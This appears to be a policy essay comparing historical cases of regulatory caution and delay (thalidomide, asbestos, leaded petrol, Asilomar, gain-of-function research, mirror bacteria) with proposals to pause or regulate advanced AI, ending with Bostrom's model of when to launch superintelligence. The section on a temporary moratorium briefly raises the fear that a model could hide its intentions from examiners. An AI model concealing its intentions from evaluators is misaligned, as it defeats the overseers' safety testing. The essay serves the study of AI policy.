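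The ban could still do harm if it moves passengers into cars with human drivers, who may crash more often on the same freeways. Data on Waymo's freeway crashes per mile would help show how much. The ban would become needless if Waymo showed that it had fixed the fault and the state still kept the cars off freeways, but a few weeks is too short a time to judge that.

### What the cases have in common

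In most of these cases, someone could measure at least a large part of the technology's benefit. Power companies record how much coal they burn, trials show whether a drug works, and insurers and police record crashes. The main exception is the drugs that companies never developed because of the 1962 law. Nobody could test those drugs, so Peltzman's estimate is one of the weakest. A claim that a safety rule is causing deaths deserves more weight when its supporters can point to a particular treatment or machine that already works.

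The possible harm was also limited. A bad drug harms the people who take it until the FDA or the company withdraws it, and farmers can stop planting a variety of rice. This is true even of nuclear power, although a reactor accident is a disaster. Because Fukushima had already happened, Jarvis and colleagues had a cost figure for the worst case and could calculate how likely an accident would have to be to change the verdict. That probability was so far above any credible estimate that the verdict would have held even if an accident cost several times more. Such a calculation would be much less useful if the worst case were a thousand times more expensive, or if nobody knew how bad it could get.

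Finally, the restrictions stayed in place as evidence in favour of the technology arrived. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, several years after economists estimated the deaths from coal. Golden Rice lost its permit in the Philippines after breeders greatly increased its beta-carotene. Attempts to measure whether American drug rules were too strict received an "exceedingly chilly reception" from the policy community, according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive. Congress did speed up drug reviews in 1992, but this was thirty years after the original law. The freeway ban does not yet fit this pattern.

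People already suspected that the rules in these cases had done harm, so the cases don't show how often caution is a mistake. They are more useful for comparison with rules on AI. A rule that delays an AI system for reading mammograms closely resembles them, because a trial can measure how many cancers the system finds and a hospital can switch it off. A rule against training more capable agents resembles them less, because its opponents can seldom name the cures it would delay and its supporters fear a harm that might spread beyond anyone's control. The record of drugs and reactors is therefore weak evidence against such a rule, unless someone can show that the harm has a limit.

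## Cases in which caution was right, came late or was lifted in time

Regulators have also made the opposite mistake and allowed products that killed or injured many people, often despite warnings. In a few other cases, scientists or governments paused a line of research and later let it resume.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Doctors abroad were prescribing it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

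The FDA gave Merrell's application to sell thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, who had worked at the agency for a month. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the agency had 60 days to object. Kelsey rejected the application four times because Merrell had sent testimonials from doctors instead of sound trials. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in the hands and feet of patients who had taken the drug, which led her to ask for proof that it did not harm a fetus. Merrell proposed a warning label instead. It withdrew the application after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

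UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* puts thalidomide's worldwide toll at about 8,000 children born with missing or malformed limbs, and perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 more who died before birth. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, ten of which came from samples that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors for what it called a trial.

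When Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide, she did not foresee the birth defects. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* notes that routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic. She asked for evidence that any seller of a safe drug should have been able to provide, and Americans lost little by waiting because they had other sedatives. The delay succeeded partly because women in other countries were taking the drug. If every country had waited, nobody would have discovered the danger without better animal tests. A country that delays an AI system can likewise learn from its use elsewhere, but only if the harm stays where the system is in use.

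### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 2001 and 2013, the European Environment Agency published two volumes on harms that had been allowed to happen. For the first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, it asked experts to date the first warnings about a hazard, find out how people responded, and describe the consequences.

Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Britain regulated the dust in 1931, but only in parts of the manufacturing process, and prosecuted just two offenders before 1969. Britain, France and the EU did not ban asbestos until the late 1990s, and Gee and Greenberg still expected it to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the following decades. According to a Dutch study for Greenpeace, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared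 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands.

Asbestos provided fire protection and improved brakes, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But most uses had substitutes by the 1970s, and some had them decades earlier, so an earlier ban would have given up much less than the journal supposed.

A pause on leaded petrol failed. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect on busy streets. The company replied that the streets would probably be free of lead, but admitted it had no experimental data. In 1924 at least eleven workers who made or studied the compound died.

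In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference on tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, and its manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service never did the follow-up research. For the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies of the compound.

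The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. The average measured blood lead level in American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points by 2015, or between two and three points per person. This estimate depends on a model of how lead affects intelligence.

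Alcohol could also stop engine knock. In 1933 the US Navy found that petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Alcohol was more expensive, so a ban on lead would have added some expense, but little compared with the damage lead did.

### How many warnings were false?

Critics of precaution can answer that such histories leave out the false alarms. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

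Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give the full list, which divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
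| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and for about two decades the FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. In the third case, the government urged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as the year before.

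The fourth case was the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. After a new strain infected soldiers in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. It stopped after 40 million people, when doctors reported a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept the choice open, but officials thought distribution would then take too long.

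Hansen and Tickner judged only 32 of the 88 cases to be either real risks or false alarms, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. Four of those 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half of the unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would be nearly a third.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that false alarms are rare.

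Their definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether regulation does more harm than good. It counts a rule as a mistake only if the danger was imaginary. Reactors can melt down, so Germany's nuclear phase-out would not count as a mistake, even though it probably killed more people than it saved. Most of the needless restrictions in the previous section would be left off this list for the same reason.

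### Steel's argument from history

Steel defends precaution with a similar record. In *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, Boyer (2019) summarises Steel's argument that governments have often taken a long time to act on serious environmental problems, and have seldom rushed into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. Steel concludes that policy leans too far towards allowing harm, and that a precautionary rule would restore the balance.

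Boyer objects that this history supports a narrower principle than Steel's, one that at most justifies government action against health or environmental catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. Whether that principle extends to AI depends on how closely AI resembles asbestos or lead, which is disputed. The philosopher Neil Manson adds in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Steel would correct for the same bias more than once, because scientists would accept weaker evidence of harm and regulators would then apply a precautionary rule to their report.

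Another objection is that lost benefits leave fewer traces than harms. In 2000 the family of a British surgeon won £1.15 million because he had died from asbestos dust he breathed as a student. Nobody can sue over a drug that a company never developed, and no doctor records its absence as a cause of death. Historians will therefore find more cases of too little caution than of too much, even if the two errors are equally common.

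This objection is sound, but some harms are nearly invisible too. No child could tell that lead had lowered their IQ by three points, and researchers took half a century to measure the loss. The historical record is good evidence that governments sometimes ignore clear warnings for decades, but not that they do so more often than they restrict too much.

### How selection distorts both lists

Experts writing for the European Environment Agency started with known hazards and looked back for the first warning of each. Anyone who does this will nearly always find one, because someone has worried about almost every technology. To learn how much weight a warning deserves, we would also have to count the similar warnings that turned out to be wrong.

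The list of false alarms is flawed in a different way, because it came mainly from writers who wanted to discredit regulation and included weak examples, such as acid rain. Refuting those examples shows that the writers were careless, but it doesn't show that needless restriction is rare.

Successful precautions are also easy to miss. People only know that Kelsey was right because other countries sold thalidomide. If a rule prevents a disaster everywhere, it may always look like a needless restriction. Neither list can include a catastrophe that killed everyone, so its absence is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

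Gee and Greenberg describe a similar mistake in asbestos factories, where workers cited the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the dust was safe. They overlooked the workers who had died of it. A fairer method would be to follow every warning, or every application to a regulator, from a given year.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another using a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, acting as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply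 in bacteria. Other work could continue, and researchers seem to have observed the pause.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. They agreed to end the moratorium and to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists would still postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

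The rules then changed with the evidence. In one test, researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the DNA far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed most of the rules within a few years, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

Laboratories did become safer, with better containment and weakened strains. But the feared danger seems to have been small, so the moratorium probably saved few lives. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, came to regret it. Given what anyone knew in 1974, though, the precaution was reasonable, since it delayed a few experiments by about seven months. Status quo bias is unlikely to explain the request, because several of the people who made it were leaders in the new technique and had the most to gain from it.

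### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, often to find out how it might become more dangerous. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked an advisory board and the National Academies to study the risks and benefits while the government wrote a policy. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them.

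The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them. It is hard to say whether this improved safety. The review panel examined only a few projects in its first five years, and in 2023 government auditors criticised the rules for not making clear which experiments needed review. Privately funded research was exempt. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding until officials had written a new policy.

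### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The scientists thought the technology was at least ten years away.

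"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that doing so would be safe. Under that recommendation, research on mirror molecules, which might serve as longer-lasting drugs, could continue. Several of the scientists who wrote the paper had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

The case against creating mirror bacteria is a well-stated precautionary claim, with a mechanism, a limited remedy and a condition for lifting the restriction. Researchers can test parts of the mechanism without making the organism, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. The condition may never be met, and the restriction would then amount to a ban. A ban is easier to defend here than for AI, because chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without bacteria.

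Critics think the danger is too remote to justify limits on basic research. People also disagree about where the limits should be, especially about whether anyone should build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Limits are easier to agree on now, before companies have invested in work that the limits would rule out.

### What separates good pauses from bad ones

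A pause with a narrow scope disrupts less research and is easier to obey. Berg's letter named two kinds of experiment, so most biologists could carry on with their work. The gain-of-function pause was also narrow, but whether it covered an experiment depended on officials' predictions of what the experiment would do to a virus, and people could dispute those predictions. The scope should therefore also be clear enough that people can tell in advance which experiments it covers.

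A pause also needs a question that someone can answer in the time available. The scientists at Asilomar asked which precautions would make the experiments safe enough to resume, and could answer provisionally by designing containment. The 1925 committee asked whether leaded petrol endangered the public, but seven months was far too short to detect the effects of a poison that accumulates over years. Its report may have made matters worse by reassuring people. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

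Finally, a pause needs a way to end that does not presuppose whether the activity is safe. The pause on recombinant DNA research had a set date for review, the Asilomar meeting, while the gain-of-function pause had no firm deadline and lasted three years. The leaded petrol pause ended on time, but nobody was required to keep checking for harm afterwards. NIH kept revising its recombinant DNA rules as test results came in, so a mistake in 1975 would have been easier to correct than the 1926 mistake of letting leaded petrol back on sale.

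These are only a few well-known cases, and the pauses differed in how much money was at stake. Few companies depended on recombinant DNA in 1974, but Ethyl was already selling leaded petrol when the committee met. AI companies have invested far more than Ethyl had, so a pause on their work would probably need independent researchers and outside enforcement, neither of which Berg's letter required.

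## Recognising institutional conservatism and the pressure against caution

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, said that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a new drug. He added that hearings to criticise its approvals were too frequent to count.

### Why unbiased officials restrict too much

People injured by a drug can be identified and can sue, but those who die waiting for one are seldom noticed. As a result, according to *Drug Kingpin* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, officials who approve a harmful product risk congressional investigations and attacks from the media and patient groups, which they rarely face for delaying a good one.

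In the example with 1 unit of benefit and 9 units of harm, the approval threshold was a 10% chance of harm. Suppose an official takes the blame for all of the harm they allow but for only a tenth of the benefit they delay. Their personal threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 1.1%. If they correctly estimate the chance of harm at 5%, they will block the technology, and the public will lose an expected 0.5 units. Training the official to avoid status quo bias would not help, because they have made no error of reasoning.

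Companies react to a cautious regulator, which makes the loss even harder to see. In Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a company gains x from the approval of a product of quality x, but the regulator gains only x − k, where k can stand for the extra quality that a legislature afraid of a safety disaster would demand. A company that expects a rejection may abandon the product instead of submitting it, so the agency has no rejection to record.

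In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood described how officials protect themselves from blame. They can present a failure favourably, hand the decision to someone else, or follow rules so rigid that nobody has to use judgment. An AI agency could protect itself by convening another expert panel or requiring every test on a fixed list, whether or not it suits the model.

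Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described a "regulatory ratchet" in *Going by the Book* (1982). Legislators add rules after an accident and seldom remove them, because whoever removes a rule gets little credit and will take the blame for the next accident. Regulators do sometimes relax rules, as the NIH did within a few years for recombinant DNA. But the people burdened by those rules were respected scientists who could explain how the rules hindered them.

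Fear of blame can also make officials too lenient. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes economist Clare Leaver's model, in which officials worried about their careers tend to favour the companies they regulate. This is because a company will complain about a harsh decision, and may expose a mistake, but will keep quiet about a generous one. So whether officials are too strict or too lenient depends on who is likely to complain. AI companies are rich and vocal, so an AI agency might fear them more than an accident that hasn't happened yet.

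In the United States, institutional conservatism is for now mostly a worry about future AI regulators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted in December that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call to slow down.

### Would a temporary pause end?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that governments would probably find a temporary AI moratorium hard to lift. Many people who want a pause fear that a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, a good test result doesn't prove that the model is safe, and Barnett doubted that anyone could supply such proof within six months, or perhaps even decades. If the pause can end only when someone proves safety, it will be extended by default.

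Barnett gave two further reasons. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so lifting it could lead to a sudden jump in capability. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump would be and the more frightening it would be to end the pause. People with other motives, such as saving their jobs, might also defend the pause. Barnett cited Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear weapons tests, which was followed by the test ban treaty of 1963.

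The nuclear testing example is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 and the United States soon resumed testing, so the pause collapsed before there was a treaty. Even a lasting restriction is needless only if the danger has passed. The treaty kept radioactive fallout out of the air, and few people now think it was a mistake.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, replied that a moratorium need not forbid everything until it ends. Research could continue, and governments could allow particular systems once experts concluded they were safe. Manheim also argued that governments should build the means to stop AI development before they know whether they will need them, because it would be too late to build them in an emergency. However, Manheim wants strict limits to remain indefinitely on any system not rigorously shown to be safe, and Barnett could fairly answer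 that this is the outcome he warned about.

Others replied that a long pause would be more likely to break down than to become permanent, because governments would feel pressure to keep up with whichever country had the laxest rules. They also doubted that states would accept the surveillance needed to enforce a ban for decades. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a permanent ban, but it means supporters of a pause have to explain why the pause would last long enough to be useful.

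Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate covers every route to such restrictions, including a ban never meant to be temporary. To judge a proposed pause, we need the chance that this particular pause would become permanent, which depends on how it is written. Barnett's argument is strong against "pause until AI is proved safe" but much weaker against a law that lapses after nine months unless the legislature renews it.

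### The pressure to release

A company's incentives can be as lopsided as an official's. Suppose it collects half of a model's 1 unit of benefit, and bankruptcy limits its own loss to 1 unit however much damage the model does. Its threshold for the chance of harm is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 33%, so it would release a model with a 20% chance of harm even though the public's expected net loss is 1 unit.

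Investors add to this pressure because they pay in advance for growth. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Two months earlier, Karpf had complained that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Many employees own shares in their company, so speaking out can be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. Few people would take that risk, so silence from employees is poor evidence that they are satisfied. Surveys of staff can also mislead, because if the most worried people leave, the results will become more optimistic even if nobody has changed their mind.

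Rivalry gives each company a reason to go ahead even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Amodei concedes that commercial competition can start a race to the bottom, and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible while skilled people are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Companies would also find it harder to copy a practice that delays a profitable launch than one that just costs money.

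According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, and said Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. So a company can resist the pressure to release, at least for a few weeks.

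Pressure against caution also affects how companies write their safety policies. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the policies of five AI companies and found that none stated how much risk would be acceptable after all precautions. Anthropic had once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. A later version of its policy still committed the company to pausing if it couldn't meet its own safety standard, but dropped that financial promise, even though pausing is much harder for a company that hasn't budgeted for it.

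Collman and colleagues think companies avoid putting numbers on the danger because honest numbers would frighten investors and lawmakers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so their view of the companies' motives is partisan. But the missing numbers and the deleted promise are easy to check.

Two policy changes in the spring of 2025 also suggest pressure against caution. In April, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. In May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for advanced models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model released under that standard. The original wording may have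 been unrealistic, but Anthropic should have corrected it before a launch depended on it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage and away from the public interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's legislative plan in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks thinks large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily pay for a $10 million audit, but the same audit would put a company with $5 million in revenue out of business.

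An exemption for small developers would answer much of this objection, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and modify. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between protecting small companies and covering all the danger. Sacks's point is a good argument for basing the rules on what a model can do, but a weaker one for having no rules.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals without making the world much safer. This is true of a long delay, but a company can take some steps alone, and its willingness to do so is useful evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay counts only slightly in its favour, because the company can delay that long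 without losing much ground.

Suspicion of the AI companies extends beyond people who oppose regulation. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the right that big business has no need to capture these rules because it created them. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, slowing down might serve the companies' commercial interests as well as being good policy.

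None of this proves capture. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, notes the editors' complaint that most people who allege capture don't try to establish it rigorously. Carpenter and Moss want the accuser to say what the public interest requires, show that policy has moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause this. Showing that a rule would benefit large companies is not enough. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models how a regulator who is only learning about products and responding to political pressure can end up favouring large firms.

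By this standard, the charge against Amodei is unproven. Anthropic has acted to influence the law, and Karpf observes that it wants the government to require the testing and auditing it already does. But its critics would have to show that the public would be better off without those requirements. A mandatory wait before a new model could help build its successor would also restrain the leading companies most, although slowing everyone down could help the leader stay ahead. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that would hurt it, such as stricter liability or inspectors it can't choose.

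### Observable signs

We can rarely see people's motives, but we can see what they write down and when they change it. Each sign in the table also has an innocent explanation, which anyone making an accusation should rule out first.

| Sign | Likely distortion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction has no date or condition for ending | Institutional conservatism | Nobody yet knows how to test for the danger |
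| The agency demands stronger evidence after a developer supplies what it asked for | Institutional conservatism | The first test turned out to be flawed |
| The agency counts harms prevented but not benefits delayed | Institutional conservatism | The benefits are too speculative to estimate |
| A company relaxes a safety threshold just before a launch | Commercial pressure | The old threshold measured the wrong thing |
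| A company shortens its testing to keep a launch date | Commercial pressure | The tests have become faster |
| A company supports only rules that it already follows | Commercial pressure | It adopted those practices because they work |

Timing often helps to show whether an organisation wants to change a safety test or threshold because it is flawed or because the organisation dislikes the result. A company that thinks a threshold is wrong can say so months before any of its models reach it. An agency that finds a flaw in its test should also be able to describe the flaw without mentioning the model that passed.

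### Remedies and how well they work

Review deadlines are the best-studied remedy for delay, because Congress imposed them on the FDA in 1992. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of them by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn. They found that the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times in the review, and that drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely to be withdrawn later. Carpenter attributes this to the agency's fear for its reputation, since investors and patient groups start to criticise it as a deadline approaches.

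Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They point out that everyone can see a missed deadline, while the harm from a hasty decision emerges slowly and is hard to measure. A deadline can therefore make regulators fear deciding too late instead of approving too much.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute this finding in *Time Enough for Safety*, which reported clear errors in the data. When they corrected these errors and allowed for other explanations, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had its record to defend, but that does not make the corrections wrong.

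Officials also hurry to meet deadlines that no law sets, such as the end of the year. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their drug approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. They linked approvals issued just before such deadlines to more hospitalisations and deaths, and recommend spreading approvals more evenly and reviewing the rushed ones again.

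Faster drug review probably still did more good than harm, so an AI regulator should have deadlines too. It would also need enough staff to meet them, which is Carpenter's main recommendation. If the agency misses a deadline, it should have to explain why in public, but a model that could do irreversible harm should not be approved automatically.

Expiry dates counter the ratchet by requiring officials to act to keep a restriction rather than to remove it. Restrictions can still outlast their expiry dates. Congress set 16 sections of the 2001 Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law, to lapse at the end of 2005, and then made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is more useful if the law also names the evidence that would justify renewal, because a legislature that renews without that evidence has to do so openly.

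Outside evaluators are meant to counter commercial pressure. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, and Hashim and colleagues report that California has proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories. Karpf doubts that voluntary arrangements will work, because evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf adds that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government puts them there and can fine the bank.

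An experiment with pollution auditors supports Karpf. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was above. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories to be assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Judging whether an AI model is safe is harder than measuring smoke, so who picks and pays the auditor should matter at least as much for AI.

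Publishing reasons would help against both distortions. Collman and colleagues want AI companies to publish their estimates of the total risk and the level at which they would stop, as NASA often does for its missions. An agency that blocks a model could also publish its estimates of the chance of harm and of the benefits it is delaying, so that outsiders could recalculate the threshold. Publishing them could make officials more timid, because critics would have more to quote after an accident. Legislators can reduce that danger by judging officials on whether the published estimates were reasonable at the time and holding hearings on the models an agency blocked as well as those it approved.

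## Estimating what a delay to advanced AI would cost

Before an agency could publish the benefits it was delaying, it would have to estimate them. Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Toby Ord, makes one of the most detailed attempts for superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want it launched, if what matters is how long and how well they live. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison.

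### The 97% limit

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

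which is true for any x below 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Someone who can wait for a safer launch has no reason to accept a 90% risk merely because it is below 97%.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

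In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk declines. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting shortens people's lives on average. Each year of waiting carries about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and the safety gained in that year no longer makes up for it.

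Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year. The best policy is then to wait about nine years, until the risk reaches p*, which is about 32%. If the risk fell by only 2% of its value each year, it would be best to launch at once, because the risk would fall too slowly to justify waiting. If the risk halved every year, the best wait would be just under four years, and the risk at launch would be about 3%. The longest waits therefore come from intermediate rates of progress.

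Bostrom then adds three complications. The table applies his formulas to the same example, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 32% |
| People value each later year 3% less | 15 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| Extra years are worth less to someone who already has many | 9 years | 31% |

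Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add far more than the value of the next few decades. The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting. The last row reflects risk aversion that most people probably share, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

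The best date also differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. The opposite follows if a life is more or less complete at 70, because then the young have the most to lose from a disaster and the old have little to gain from success. Bostrom rejects that view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

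### Why Bostrom prefers a late, short pause

Safety research probably doesn't advance at a steady rate. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system in isolation and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months, slower progress for a year or so, and then diminishing returns. He summarizes the policy he draws from this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for a few months or a few years once such a system exists. In some, it is even worth speeding up earlier development to reach that productive stage sooner.

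If developers can test a system before launch, the best launch date depends on the results. In Bostrom's model, developers start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If safety doesn't improve between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

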